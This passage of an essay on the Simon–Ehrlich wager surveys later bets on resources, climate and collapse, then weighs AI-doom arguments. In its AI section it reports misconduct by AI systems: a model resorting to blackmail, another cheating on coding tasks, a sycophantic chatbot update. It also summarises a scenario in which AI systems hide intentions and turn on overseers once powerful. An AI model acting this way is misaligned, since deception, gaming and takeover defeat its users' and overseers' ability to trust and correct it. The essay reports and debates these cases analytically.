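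Bad feeling made agreement less likely. In his 1996 article, Simon accused some forecasters of knowingly exaggerating, and quoted Schneider as if he had advised scientists to stretch the truth. APS News later printed a correction saying the quotation was wrong. Simon had noticed the error himself, but his message reached the newspaper after the issue went to press. He did find other people to bet with, including a forestry professor who bet against him on the price of timber.

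### What prices miss

The 2026 Legal Planet recollection by Ehrlich's friend argues that the failed rematch matters more than the bet that took place. On this account, the metals showed that markets respond to scarcity when people buy and sell the scarce thing. The 15 trends showed where markets don't respond, because the most valuable things the environment provides are public goods. Many people can use a public good at once without using it up, and nobody can easily keep it from those who don't pay. A stable climate is the usual example. Nobody sells it, so no price rises when it becomes scarce, and an inventor who helped preserve it would have no customers. Carbon taxes and tradable emission permits are attempts to create the missing price.

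The argument is strong for the atmosphere, and it answers Simon with his own theory, in which a price rise starts the process that ends a shortage. But it covers less of the list than the essay implies. The five atmospheric trends and the loss of species are public goods, and tropical forests partly are. Cropland, soil and grain belong to people who buy and sell them. Nobody owns ocean fish, but they aren't public goods either, because each boat's catch leaves less for the others. AIDS deaths and the wealth gap have little to do with the argument.

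Simon partly answered this in *The Ultimate Resource*, where he accepted that pollution does real harm and argued that people should weigh it against the benefits of whatever produces it. Legal Planet cites lung disease as proof that dirty air harms human welfare, and Simon could have agreed and offered to bet on lung disease. If environmental damage hurts people, the harm should eventually appear in deaths, illness or income, and those measures also reflect whatever people do to protect themselves.

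A ten-year bet on human welfare would miss most of the harm from carbon dioxide emitted in 1995, because the gas stays in the air for a very long time and the warming takes decades to develop. The concentration was about 364 parts per million when Simon issued his challenge and 423 in 2023, according to *May 12, 1995* (2023), a post on the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays. Welfare measures show only the net effect on people so far. For a slow problem, an environmental measure can give an earlier warning, but it can also give a false one, as firewood would have done.

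Sabin is sceptical of Simon here too. He agrees that markets could handle environmental problems if prices included external costs (harm to people outside the transaction), but calls this "a big if". Simon liked to cite the improvement in American air and water against environmentalists, but Sabin notes that it happened partly because their warnings led to regulation. Asked in 1996 whether doomsayers had helped in this way, Simon replied that people who warn of real trouble do help, but that he knew of no evidence that false warnings do good on balance.

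Ehrlich seems to have changed his mind about part of this. According to his friend, he admitted that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how strongly markets push down commodity prices. "Show me someone who hasn't changed their mind in thirty years," he said, "and I'll show you an idiot." He also said he had come to see how important public goods are. This account is one friend's memory of private conversations, published after Ehrlich's death, and it fits poorly with the Ehrlichs' 1996 book, in which they blamed the loss partly on a recession and on oil prices.

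The reported admission is believable partly because it concerns only the price of traded materials, which Ehrlich had called a minor point as soon as he lost. He did not change his mind on the larger question. In a 2011 interview that Sabin quotes, he said that humans were on track to "destroy their life support systems", and that society as we know it would then collapse.

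## How did similar bets between optimists and pessimists end?

Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet, but other optimists and pessimists bet on resources, the climate and, in one case, the survival of civilisation. The pessimists won about as often as the optimists, and one of them won a bet against Simon.

### Simon's timber bet

In 1996, the year after he turned down the 15 trends, Simon bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University in Alabama, $1,000 that the real price of pine timber would fall rather than rise over the next five years. Simon paid in 1997, about four years early, because he expected the price to stay above its 1996 level, and it did. The profile *Paul R. Ehrlich* on the book-trading website PaperBackSwap attributes the outcome to "market and extra-market forces".

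The extra-market forces probably included the US government's restrictions on logging in the Pacific Northwest, which sent buyers to the pine forests of the South. Simon could have complained about government interference, but timber was a risky choice for him anyway. In his theory, a high price leads to new supply, but a pine takes about 25 years to grow big enough for a sawmill, so newly planted trees could not have brought the price down within five years.

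### Two bets on oil

South also won a bet on oil. In 1999, when oil was about $12 a barrel and *The Economist* asked in a headline whether $5 was next, he offered to bet any economist $1,000 that the price would be above $12 in 2010. Nobody accepted. In October 2000, when oil had reached $30, Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi, an economist at the University of the West Indies, bet him $1,000 that the real price would fall to $25 by 2010. The price was $81 in January 2010, or about $65 in 2000 dollars. Madjd-Sadjadi paid South $1,242, the stake plus inflation.

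The other oil bet is better known. Matthew Simmons, who ran a Houston investment bank specialising in energy, believed in peak oil, the theory that world production was about to start declining. In August 2005 the *New York Times Magazine* published his forecast that oil prices would soar. John Tierney, the journalist who had reported Simon's victory in 1990, called Simmons to propose a bet. Tierney admitted in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010) that he had known little about Saudi oil and was following a rule he had learned from Simon, his friend and mentor. Simmons would win if oil averaged at least $200 a barrel over 2010 in 2005 dollars, about three times the price when they made the bet. Each side put up $5,000, and Simon's widow Rita provided half of Tierney's share.

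Oil reached $145 in the summer of 2008, then fell below $50 when the recession hit. At the end of that year a *Baltimore Sun* columnist asked Simmons whether he had second thoughts. "God, no," he replied, explaining that 2010 was "an eternity from now". The average for 2010 was just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (2010) calculated that oil would have had to reach $52,831 a barrel on 31 December for Simmons to win. He had died that August, and the colleagues handling his affairs awarded the money to Tierney and Rita Simon.

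If the two men had bet only on whether oil would cost more than its 2005 price of about $65, as Simon and Ehrlich did with metals, the winner would have depended on the date they chose. Simmons would have won in the summer of 2008, lost that December, and won narrowly in 2010, when the real price was up 9 per cent. With the threshold at $200, he would have lost on any date in those five years, because even the 2008 peak was worth only roughly $130 in 2005 dollars. His friend Steve Andrews, another believer in peak oil, called it "a bet too far" but thought Simmons was right that the era of cheap oil had ended.

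At the same oil price of about $80, a pessimist therefore won one bet and an optimist won the other. South only needed oil, which started at $30, to stay above $25, whereas Simmons needed it to triple.

*The PR of PO* (2005), on the economics blog Econbrowser, doubted that Simmons was really backing his forecast and argued that he wanted publicity for the idea of $200 oil. It also argued that peak-oil believers had to explain why so many investors would gladly have taken Tierney's side. A blogger in Reason's *Against the Smart Money?* at first doubted that five years was long enough for Simon's theory to work, but agreed that Simmons had made a "sucker bet" after learning how far $200 was from the futures price.

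Simmons would have done better buying oil than betting against Tierney. If he had spent his $5,000 on oil at $65 a barrel and the price had reached $200, he would have made about $10,400 before storage costs, about twice what Tierney could have paid him. At the actual 2010 price, he would have gained about $460 after inflation instead of losing $5,000.

### Bets on the temperature

In bets about the climate, the pessimists are the people who expect warming. The climate scientist James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, offered to bet $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record. He agreed that the same year would have to set a record on land, at the ocean surface and in the lower atmosphere. Hugh Ellsaesser, a climatologist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who doubted greenhouse warming, accepted. 1990 set all three records, and Ellsaesser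 paid in January 1991, three months after Ehrlich had paid Simon, saying of Hansen, "I think he lucked out."

How bold Hansen's forecast was depends on when he made it. Meadows, writing in March 1991, dates the offer to the summer of 1990, when Hansen could already have seen several warm months of that year. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, dates the bet to 1989. Hansen was also lucky in the years the bet covered, because he would have lost the same bet on 1992 to 1994 after the Pinatubo eruption.

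In 2005 the British climate scientist James Annan bet two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, $10,000 that the world would be warmer in 2012–17 than in 1998–2003. He won, but they did not pay. The outcome depended little on chance, because six-year averages smooth out hot and cold years and the midpoints of the two periods are 14 years apart. At 0.02 °C a year, the warming rate Annan used, the expected warming was about 0.28 °C.

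Annan's £100 bet with the astrophysicist David Whitehouse depended much more on luck. Whitehouse had argued that warming had stopped, and in 2007 the BBC radio programme *More or Less* arranged a bet on whether HadCRUT, a British global temperature series, would show a new record by the end of 2011. Annan put his chance of winning at 87.5 per cent, according to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics. But a few years of warming add only about 0.1 °C, which natural variation can easily hide. There was no new record, so Annan lost.

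If Whitehouse would have given a new record an even chance, the result was four times as probable on his view as on Annan's (0.5 ÷ 0.125), a higher likelihood ratio than the rough figure of 2 for the metals bet. The result was misleading, since 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a record. It also depended on the version of the data. In March 2012, two months after the programme declared Annan the loser, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, published a revised HadCRUT with more Arctic stations, and it ranked 2010 as the warmest year so far.

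The economist Chris Hope bet two climate sceptics, the geologist Ian Plimer and the engineer Sir Alan Rudge, £1,000 each that 2015 would be hotter than 2008. In 2011 he hedged with Annan, who would pay him £3,333 if 2015 was cooler and collect £666 if it was warmer. This guaranteed Hope a profit of about £1,333 either way, because Plimer and Rudge had accepted even odds on a cooler 2015 while Annan offered five to one against it. The year 2015 was warmer, so Hope kept £1,334 and Annan received £666.

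Some people who bet on climate warnings lost. RealClimate reports that William Connolley, an early contributor to the site, regularly won money from people who forecast a sudden collapse of summer sea ice, including the climate writer Joe Romm. Connolley accepted that the ice was shrinking, but bet that it would keep shrinking at about the same rate.

### The collapse of civilisation by 2020

In 1995 Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired*, interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, an author who opposed modern technology and was known for smashing computers. Sale's latest book predicted that society would collapse "within not more than a few decades", according to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's 25 year bet with a neo-Luddite has been decided* (2021). Kelly pressed him for a date. In CounterPunch's *2020* (2019), Sale recalls that he had given the timing no thought and "blurted out" 2020 because it sounded familiar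 from eye tests.

Kelly bet him $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of three disasters: a global currency collapse, significant warfare between rich and poor, and environmental disasters of some size. They gave their cheques to William Patrick, who had edited books by both of them, and later agreed that he would judge the result.

Patrick ruled on 31 December 2020, and Kelly (2021) prints the whole decision in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*. Patrick scored the three disasters separately, like rounds in a boxing match. Sale won on the environment because of the fires, floods, hurricanes and record warmth of 2020. Kelly easily won on the economy because the main currencies were sound and the Dow Jones index had recently reached 30,000. War between rich and poor was a toss-up "with an edge to Kirk" (Sale). This put Sale slightly ahead on rounds, but Patrick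 decided that "convergence" required all three disasters, so Kelly won in what Patrick called "a squeaker".

Kelly thought the phrase "not even close" had made the bet harder for him than it should have been. He had made up the terms on the spot, and he later called "close" an arbitrary word that he would not have allowed in a written contract. He had expected an easy win, but the bet came due during a pandemic, which hurt his case. Even so, he offered Sale double or nothing on 2045, and Sale did not accept.

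Sale had already published a book, *The Collapse of 2020*, which argues that all three collapses had begun, according to BookTrib's *The Collapse of 2020 by Kirkpatrick Sale* (2020). He rejected the ruling. *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (Rad Geek, 2021) quotes his response in *Wired*, "I cannot accept that I lost", and Kelly's reply that this was "a gentleman's bet" and Sale was a cad. Sale seems not to have paid. Patrick held the cheques, but that was little help because a bank need not honour a cheque written 25 years earlier.

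The economist Michael Giberson saw the same pattern after Tierney's win. He wrote in *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses* that such bets "don't settle arguments" and that the dispute goes on, although money may change hands.

### Which bets do people remember?

| Bet and stake | Proxy | Winner | Did the loser pay? | Effect of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon v. Ehrlich, 1980–90, $1,000 of metals | Real price of five metals | Optimist | Yes | Ehrlich would have won in most other ten-year windows |
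| Hansen v. Ellsaesser, 1990–92, $100 | A record warm year on three measures | Pessimist | Yes | Hansen would have lost on 1992–94 |
| Kelly v. Sale, 1995–2020, $1,000 | A judge's verdict on three disasters | Optimist | Apparently not | The pandemic year made it close |
| Simon v. South, 1996–2001, $1,000 | Real price of pine timber | Pessimist | Yes, in 1997 | Too short for new trees to grow |
| Madjd-Sadjadi v. South, 2000–10, $1,000 | Real price of oil | Pessimist | Yes, with inflation | It spanned a long rise in oil prices |
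| Annan v. Mashnich and Bashkirtsev, 2005–17, $10,000 | Six-year average temperatures | Pessimist | No | Long enough for the trend to show |
| Simmons v. Tierney, 2005–10, $5,000 a side | Average real oil price in 2010 | Optimist | Yes, after his death | It changed the margin but not the winner |
| Annan v. Whitehouse, 2007–11, £100 | A new record in HadCRUT | Optimist | Presumably | Too short for the trend to show reliably |
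| Hope v. Plimer and Rudge, to 2015, £1,000 each | Temperature in 2015 against 2008 | Pessimist | Presumably | 2008 was a cool year for its decade |

Pessimists won five of these nine bets and optimists won four. Including Connolley's win over Romm, each side won five. Each side won two of the four bets on resource prices.

Simon, the optimist, won the famous bet, but its fame is poor evidence that optimists usually win. If all nine bets had been coin tosses, optimists would have had a 99.8 per cent chance of winning at least one. The Simon–Ehrlich bet probably became famous because Ehrlich was a celebrity, the bet lasted a decade, and he was wrong about the subject that had made him famous. Hansen's $100 bet was over within months, and few people outside forestry would have followed a bet on pine.

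Tierney also contributed to the selection. He made the metals bet famous in 1990 and retold the story in a 2010 column, where he concluded that "you can usually make money betting against" doomsday predictions. He left out the oil bet that South had won earlier that year and the timber bet that Simon had lost, which left Simon with one win and one loss.

These nine bets aren't a random sample either. Annan sought people who would bet against a well-measured trend, and Tierney sought someone who expected resource prices to soar, so each side's wins partly reflect its choice of opponents. The sample also leaves out offers that never became bets. Annan tried to bet with Richard Lindzen, a prominent sceptic of large warming, but they could not agree on odds and later disagreed about what odds Lindzen had wanted. According to Slashdot's *What Happened to a Climate Change Denier's 10-Year Wager?*,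 the forecaster Joe Bastardi offered in 2011 to bet on ten years of cooling and withdrew when someone accepted.

Some of the offers that no one accepted would have been bad bets for the people who made them. A reader's comment on Henderson (2009) quotes a 1998 offer to bet the economist Paul Krugman $10,000 that any five natural resources he chose would be cheaper in ten years. If Krugman had accepted and named Ehrlich's five metals, the bet would have covered the best ten-year period for a pessimist since 1900.

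Other offers covered a period that favoured the person making them. A columnist in the Cato Institute's *fighting fire facts* offered even money on a cooling trend from January 1998 to the end of 2007. The columnist made the offer after 1998 had ended as the warmest year on record, so the period was already known to start with a hot year.

The pessimists who won had also bet on modest things, such as another warm year or a price that stayed above its starting level. Simmons, Sale and Romm bet on drastic changes, and all three lost. Ehrlich and Annan lost too, though their bets were modest.

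Pessimists also have trouble profiting from bets on drastic outcomes. Sale told Kelly in 1995 that the dollar would be worthless by 2020. If Sale had been right, Kelly's $1,000 would have been worthless too. Bets on the end of the world through AI have the same problem, but more severely.

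## Why do arguments about AI risk bring up the wager?

Writers who doubt that AI could end in catastrophe often bring up Ehrlich but seldom mention his bet. One exception is the Economic Times column *Why I am an Opt’AI’mist* (2025), which is about warnings of human extinction. The columnist argues that people also predicted ruinous shortages and a nuclear winter, that neither came, and that the Simon–Ehrlich bet is a good example of human ingenuity. Nuclear winter is an odd example, because it is the cold and dark that scientists expect after a large nuclear war, and there has never been one.

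Technology writers knew about the wager long before AI risk became a public subject. *Wired* made a hero of Simon in the 1990s, and Karpf complains that the magazine dismissed a list of environmental fears on little more evidence than Simon's $576.07 win.

People now use the story against AI pessimists in three ways. Some compare the pessimists with Ehrlich, others challenge them to bet money as he did, and others complain that nobody could settle a claim about AI doom the way Simon and Ehrlich settled their claims about metals. Most who make the comparison cite Ehrlich's forecasts and leave out the bet. The best-known versions of the other two arguments mention neither Simon nor Ehrlich.

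### Yudkowsky as the new Ehrlich

The usual target is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI is that it kills everyone. Archie McKenzie replied within days in Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). He opens with Ehrlich's prophecy that the end will come within 15 years and remarks that it could pass for Yudkowsky's. He thinks both men have too much reputation at stake to question themselves, and predicts that Yudkowsky "will keep shouting 'the end is nigh' long after the crowd has moved on". The essay, which HumanProgress reprinted, never mentions Simon or the bet.

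McKenzie's more serious point is that governments can do harm when they believe a false alarm. He blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. He sees similarities in Yudkowsky's proposals to track every sale of the chips that train AI and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. He argues that even a six-month pause would kill people whom new drugs could have saved.

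Ehrlich deserves some of the blame, but not all of it. Desrochers (2026), in *A Re-Look at ‘The Bet’ (Simon, Ehrlich, and Paul Sabin)*, accepts that nobody should hold Ehrlich responsible for policies that governments adopted before he was famous, but condemns him for promoting mass sterilisation. McKenzie is still right that a false alarm can do great harm, and this part of his comparison doesn't depend on the bet.

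Ehrlich's death in March 2026 revived the comparison. James Pethokoukis, in *America's worst public intellectual, RIP* (Faster, Please!), asks readers to imagine that *The Tonight Show* still drew 10 or 15 million viewers and that its host talked seriously with Yudkowsky once or twice a year for a decade. He isn't sure this would change public opinion, but he doubts that advocates of AI, himself included, would be any less worried. He is concerned about how many people a pessimist can reach, whether or not the pessimist is right.

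Other writers did retell the bet that month, to judge Ehrlich's views about population and resources. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) cites it as proof of his overconfidence. RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) is just as hostile to him but says the bet gets "a bit too much play", because commodity prices peaked in 1980.

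In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) quotes him alongside Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the next ten years.

### The demand to bet

Bryan Caplan wants AI pessimists to bet on their predictions. Caplan (2017) announced a bet with Yudkowsky on whether AI will end the world before 2030, and Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced one with Greg Colburn on the same terms. In both, the optimist pays at the start and the pessimist repays more if the world survives. In the second post, Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. "If doomers took their pessimistic view seriously," he writes, "they obviously would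 so borrow."

That post mentions neither Simon nor Ehrlich, but on Bet On It, Caplan uses their history to argue that people should back their opinions with bets.

Caplan moves too quickly from a belief in doom to a reason to borrow. Suppose someone borrows $10,000 at 8 per cent interest and owes about $13,600 in four years, but only if the world still exists. The expected repayment is less than the loan only if the chance of doom within those four years is above about 26 per cent. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent holds an alarming view but would still expect to lose by borrowing. The loan would also leave them poorer if the world survived, which they think more likely. Caplan's argument has more force against Yudkowsky, who thinks doom is the most likely outcome of superhuman AI, but even he would have reason to borrow only if he expected that AI before the loan came due.

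The economist Tyler Cowen has asked a similar question about financial markets, which is why people who are so sure of disaster don't trade on it. A blogger at Strange Loop Canon set out to answer it and changed his mind along the way. Some pessimists say they got rich by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but he points out that they were betting on AI becoming important rather than deadly. There is no trade for someone who expects the end to come without warning, but someone who expects things to go visibly wrong first could bet on market turmoil or on crashes in particular industries, at the risk of going broke before other investors came to agree.

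The 1980 bet also shows that a stake can demonstrate someone's sincerity without showing that they are right. By accepting Simon's terms, Ehrlich showed that he believed his theory of metal prices, but the theory was tested only when the bet was settled. In his remark about borrowing, Caplan questions the pessimists' sincerity, but insincerity was not the problem with Ehrlich's forecasts.

### The complaint that nobody can test the claim

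In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that present training methods will give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the argument makes no testable predictions about current systems, and call it "an unfalsifiable theory that only ever explains data after the fact". They have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work. They mention neither Ehrlich nor the wager.

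Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the behaviour of current systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list episodes that they think fit their theory, such as the AI model Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so they suggest human-like drives rather than alien ones. When a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares say that its developers trained it to sound friendly and that this tells us little. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone.

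Counting bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour is partly justified. If a company trains a system to be pleasant, we should expect pleasant answers whether or not the training has changed anything deeper, so the answers hardly favour either view. Blackmail despite that training is less likely if the training works well, so it is evidence that training is unreliable. It is much weaker evidence that everyone will die, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for predictions that connect the two claims.

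Critics have said much the same of Ehrlich. According to Breakthrough Journal's *The Cruelty Is the Point*, his whole project was "invulnerable to falsification", and as late as 2023 he admitted to some mistakes "but no basic ones". Yet he is famous because his forecasts failed. Both descriptions can be accurate because he made dated forecasts based on his theory and kept the theory when they failed.

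It is harder to criticize the same AI forecast both for failing and for being too vague to fail. To say that Yudkowsky has repeated Ehrlich's error, a critic needs to point to a failed forecast by Yudkowsky, but Barnett and colleagues say that he makes none clear enough to fail. The closest McKenzie finds to a clear forecast is a remark that children conceived in 2022 have only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they should reach in about 2028. If they do reach it, the remark will not have been proved wrong, because it gave them a fair chance of doing so.

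A clearer test is possible. *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, asks whether Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong if AI systems came to earn a larger share of world output than human workers do and people survived the next two years. Traders have put the chance at 46 per cent. Like a test of nuclear winter, this test gives a result only after people have taken the risk, which is a reason to look for earlier evidence but doesn't make the forecast false.

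### The comparison with Ehrlich, step by step

As an argument that AI is unlikely to end in catastrophe, the comparison needs four steps:

1. Ehrlich confidently forecast a catastrophe, and it did not happen.
2. It did not happen because people responded to the problem as it developed.
3. People who forecast a catastrophe from AI resemble Ehrlich.
4. People will respond to the dangers of AI in the same way, and in time.

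The first step is true, and the failed famine forecasts support it far better than the metal prices do. Reason reports that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37 per cent in 1969–71 to 8.2 per cent in 2024, while the world's death rate fell by a third. The price of a basket of metals over one decade was only modest evidence about scarcity. Writers who cite Ehrlich without mentioning the bet are therefore using the better evidence against him, perhaps unintentionally.

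The second step holds well for food, since farmers raised output faster than the population grew. It holds only partly for the five metals, because a cartel's bankruptcy and Chinese exports did so much to lower their prices. Simon's admirers also tend to overlook responses that were prompted by warnings. Sabin argues that nations would never have agreed in 1987 to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals if scientists had not raised the alarm. The ozone scare could now pass for another disaster that never came, but it was avoided partly because people believed the warning.

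AI pessimists resemble Ehrlich in their certainty and in the drastic remedies some of them propose. But the comparison leaves out that Ehrlich studied butterflies and warned about farms and mines that other people ran, whereas Coxon worked in the AI industry and says that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. This is weak evidence, since it is one former employee's account of his colleagues, and people may exaggerate the power of what they make.

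The two fears are also nearly opposite. Ehrlich feared that invention would not keep up with population growth, while Yudkowsky fears that people will succeed in inventing superhuman AI. If Simon was right that people solve the technical problems they are paid to solve, superhuman AI becomes more likely. But his record on metals gives no direct evidence about whether its builders could control it.

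Critics of environmentalism have already made the same argument about climate change. According to Sabin, conservative commentators often cited the bet as proof that environmentalists were fear-mongers, and in 2009 the energy scholar Robert Bradley tied "climate alarmism" to the neo-Malthusianism of the 1970s. But Ehrlich's mistakes about famine were not evidence about carbon dioxide, and the world kept warming. The critics may have been right to doubt some of the more extreme forecasts, but they could not tell which ones by comparing them with Ehrlich's.

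Yudkowsky and Soares also use historical examples. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, quotes their claim that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, such as Chernobyl and the *Titanic*. These cases show that confident reassurance can be wrong, just as Ehrlich's case shows that confident alarm can be. Finding out how often each happens would take a count of past forecasts, which neither side's examples provide.

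### What would do the work of a price?

The argument depends most on the fourth step. In Simon's theory, a rising price rewarded whoever found a remedy, so one could arrive even if nobody believed Ehrlich. AI has no single equivalent of that price, but several things could play part of its role.

| Corrective | What sets it off | Who gains from a remedy | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal prices | A shortage, even if nobody forecast it | Anyone who finds more metal or a substitute | Costs that buyers don't pay, such as pollution |
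| Demand for reliable AI | Faults that customers notice | The developer with the more reliable system | Faults that customers like, or harm to other people |
| Regulation | Warnings or accidents that persuade officials | The public, more than any one firm | Slow legislation, or developers beyond its reach |
| Public reaction to incidents | Harm that people can see and trace to AI | Firms and politicians who respond | Harm that comes without a smaller warning first |

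Commercial demand is the closest match to Simon's mechanism. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* argues that engineers make technology safe as they build it, because otherwise nobody would use it. This argument holds for some of the faults that Yudkowsky and Soares list. They mention, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model, regularly cheated on coding tasks. Programmers who pay for working code have good reason to switch to a model that doesn't cheat, if they notice the cheating.

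They also mention an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Demand is a poorer guide in this case, because customers who are flattered may not complain. It fails altogether when the harm falls on someone else. For example, a fraudster may be satisfied with a dependable system that harms the fraud's victims. Markets neglect damage to the atmosphere for the same reason.

Regulation can fill such gaps, and Sabin gives encouraging examples. Environmentalists forced manufacturers to take lead out of petrol and paint and to clean up car exhausts, generally at a much lower cost than critics had feared. This took years of struggle, and they had to persuade people that the danger was real, whereas people respond to a rising copper price without being persuaded. The comparison with Ehrlich can therefore weaken its own fourth step. If officials learn from the wager to discount every warning,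 they are less likely to regulate, and regulation is one of the responses that are supposed to keep AI safe. Sabin thinks Simon's optimism had a similar effect on efforts to solve environmental problems.

Sabin also describes the harm done by too much pessimism. Fear of scarcity has led governments to impose price controls and make plans that assumed high resource prices would last. Regulators who act on a mistaken forecast about AI could make similar errors, as in McKenzie's example of the undiscovered drugs.

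The public could react to incidents faster than legislators do. According to Strange Loop Canon, many people already dislike AI, mostly for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, such as its energy use, and would probably come round quickly to the pessimists' side if they saw signs that the technology is hard to steer. But the harm would have to be small enough to learn from.

Barnett and colleagues make the best case that all this will be enough. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing one version after another and fixing what went wrong. In Barnett and colleagues' account, OpenAI did the same from GPT-1 to GPT-5. It put its models into use and patched the problems it saw, and the models became far more obedient to their users without OpenAI ever discovering a master solution.

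Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method stops working once an AI could win a fight with humanity. Developers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to do that, and the ideas then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage like this, in which people can watch for problems and correct them.

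A gradual rise in AI's power answers the worry that AI will cause harm faster than people can correct it. Metal markets also needed time to adjust, since new copper mines take years to open, and buyers could wait because the delay cost them only money. But gradual progress helps only if faults show up while the systems are still weak. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons that grow up slowly, give no trouble, and turn on their keepers once they are all mature. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist and that nothing observed so far suggests that AI systems have such a plan. Both sides would learn a lot from evidence on whether AI systems behave differently when they have more power or think nobody is watching.

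A good record of repairs also gives little evidence about the risk of a failure that nobody can repair. Suppose, for illustration, that developers fix every ordinary fault, but each new generation of systems carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Until one happened, the record would look exactly like the one that Barnett and colleagues describe. Nobody knows whether the real figure is 1 per cent or effectively zero. Metals don't carry this risk, because running short of tin in one decade doesn't stop anyone from finding more in the next.

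### Did the wager harden both camps?

Sabin thinks the quarrel made both men's arguments worse. He writes that rivals sometimes improve each other's thinking, but that Ehrlich and Simon had audiences that encouraged dramatic claims, and neither would concede anything. Ehrlich kept forecasting collapse, while Simon claimed that people would one day make copper out of other metals and that the population could keep growing for thousands of years.

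In Sabin's account, the damage spread to American climate politics. The judge Richard Posner wrote that by crying wolf, Ehrlich had helped the people who consider environmentalism "a lunatic movement". Conservatives who had seen the famine forecasts fail treated climate science as the next false alarm. Sabin shows that commentators cited the bet, but not that it changed anyone's mind. He also mentions that fossil-fuel companies spent money on spreading doubt, which would have kept the opposition going even without the bet. The wager probably gave people a good story to support a view they already held.

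Desrochers and his co-author Vincent Geloso call Sabin's search for a middle ground futile because they consider the two positions mutually exclusive, and they object that the book makes Simon the villain. But the positions exclude each other only if they are about the same things. Simon could be right about metals, which people buy and sell, while Ehrlich was right about air, which nobody owns. Desrochers also writes that Simon never resorted to personal attacks, which is hard to reconcile with Simon's accusation that some forecasters knowingly exaggerated.

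The reactions to Ehrlich's death fit Sabin's description. A contributor to Breakthrough Journal wrote, "I come not to add nuance, but to pile on." In *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, Nater (2026) defended Ehrlich on behalf of Population Connection, a group Ehrlich helped to found, and said the coverage showed how "growthism" had brainwashed the world.

People arguing about AI have picked up some of the same habits. McKenzie calls Yudkowsky a doomsday cultist. Barnett and colleagues warn against dismissing him as a religious leader, then describe his methods as theology. They report that their own critics accuse them of working to destroy the world. When a reader reposted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenters soon turned to money. One found it hard to trust an essay whose authors run a company that speeds up AI. Another answered that Yudkowsky's institute pays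 him $600,000 a year and would lose its donors if he decided the danger was small. A third thought that salary was modest by the standards of the AI industry, and added that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

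## Does the wager show that people who predict catastrophe forecast badly?

The metals bet is weak evidence about Ehrlich's skill as a forecaster, and even weaker evidence about other people who predict disasters. Ehrlich's forecasts about food are a much better test, because he chose the subject, gave dates and expressed almost no doubt.

### What Ehrlich forecast

*The Population Bomb* opened with the claim that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He made more such forecasts over the next few years, several with clear dates.

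| Made in | Forecast | Due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Hundreds of millions starve and the world death rate rises | 1970s | The death rate fell |
| 1968 | India cannot feed 200 million more people | 1980 | Harvests soared, and Indians ate more per head as their numbers doubled over the following decades |
| 1970 | 100 to 200 million people starve each year | 1980 | The death rate fell |
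| 1970 | All important sea animals die out, and people flee the coasts because of the smell of dead fish | 1980 | Neither happened |
| 1971 | Britain is a group of poor islands with 70 million hungry people | 2000 | Britain was a rich country of about 59 million |

The United Nations keeps no official count of deaths from hunger, but the world death rate is a good indirect check on Ehrlich's starvation forecasts. According to the encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, the rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90. If by "hundreds of millions" Ehrlich meant only 200 million deaths over ten years, that would be 20 million extra deaths a year in a world of about 4 billion people, enough to raise the rate from 13 to about 18. His 1970 forecast would have raised it to between 38 and 63. The famines of the 1970s were far too small to raise the world rate.

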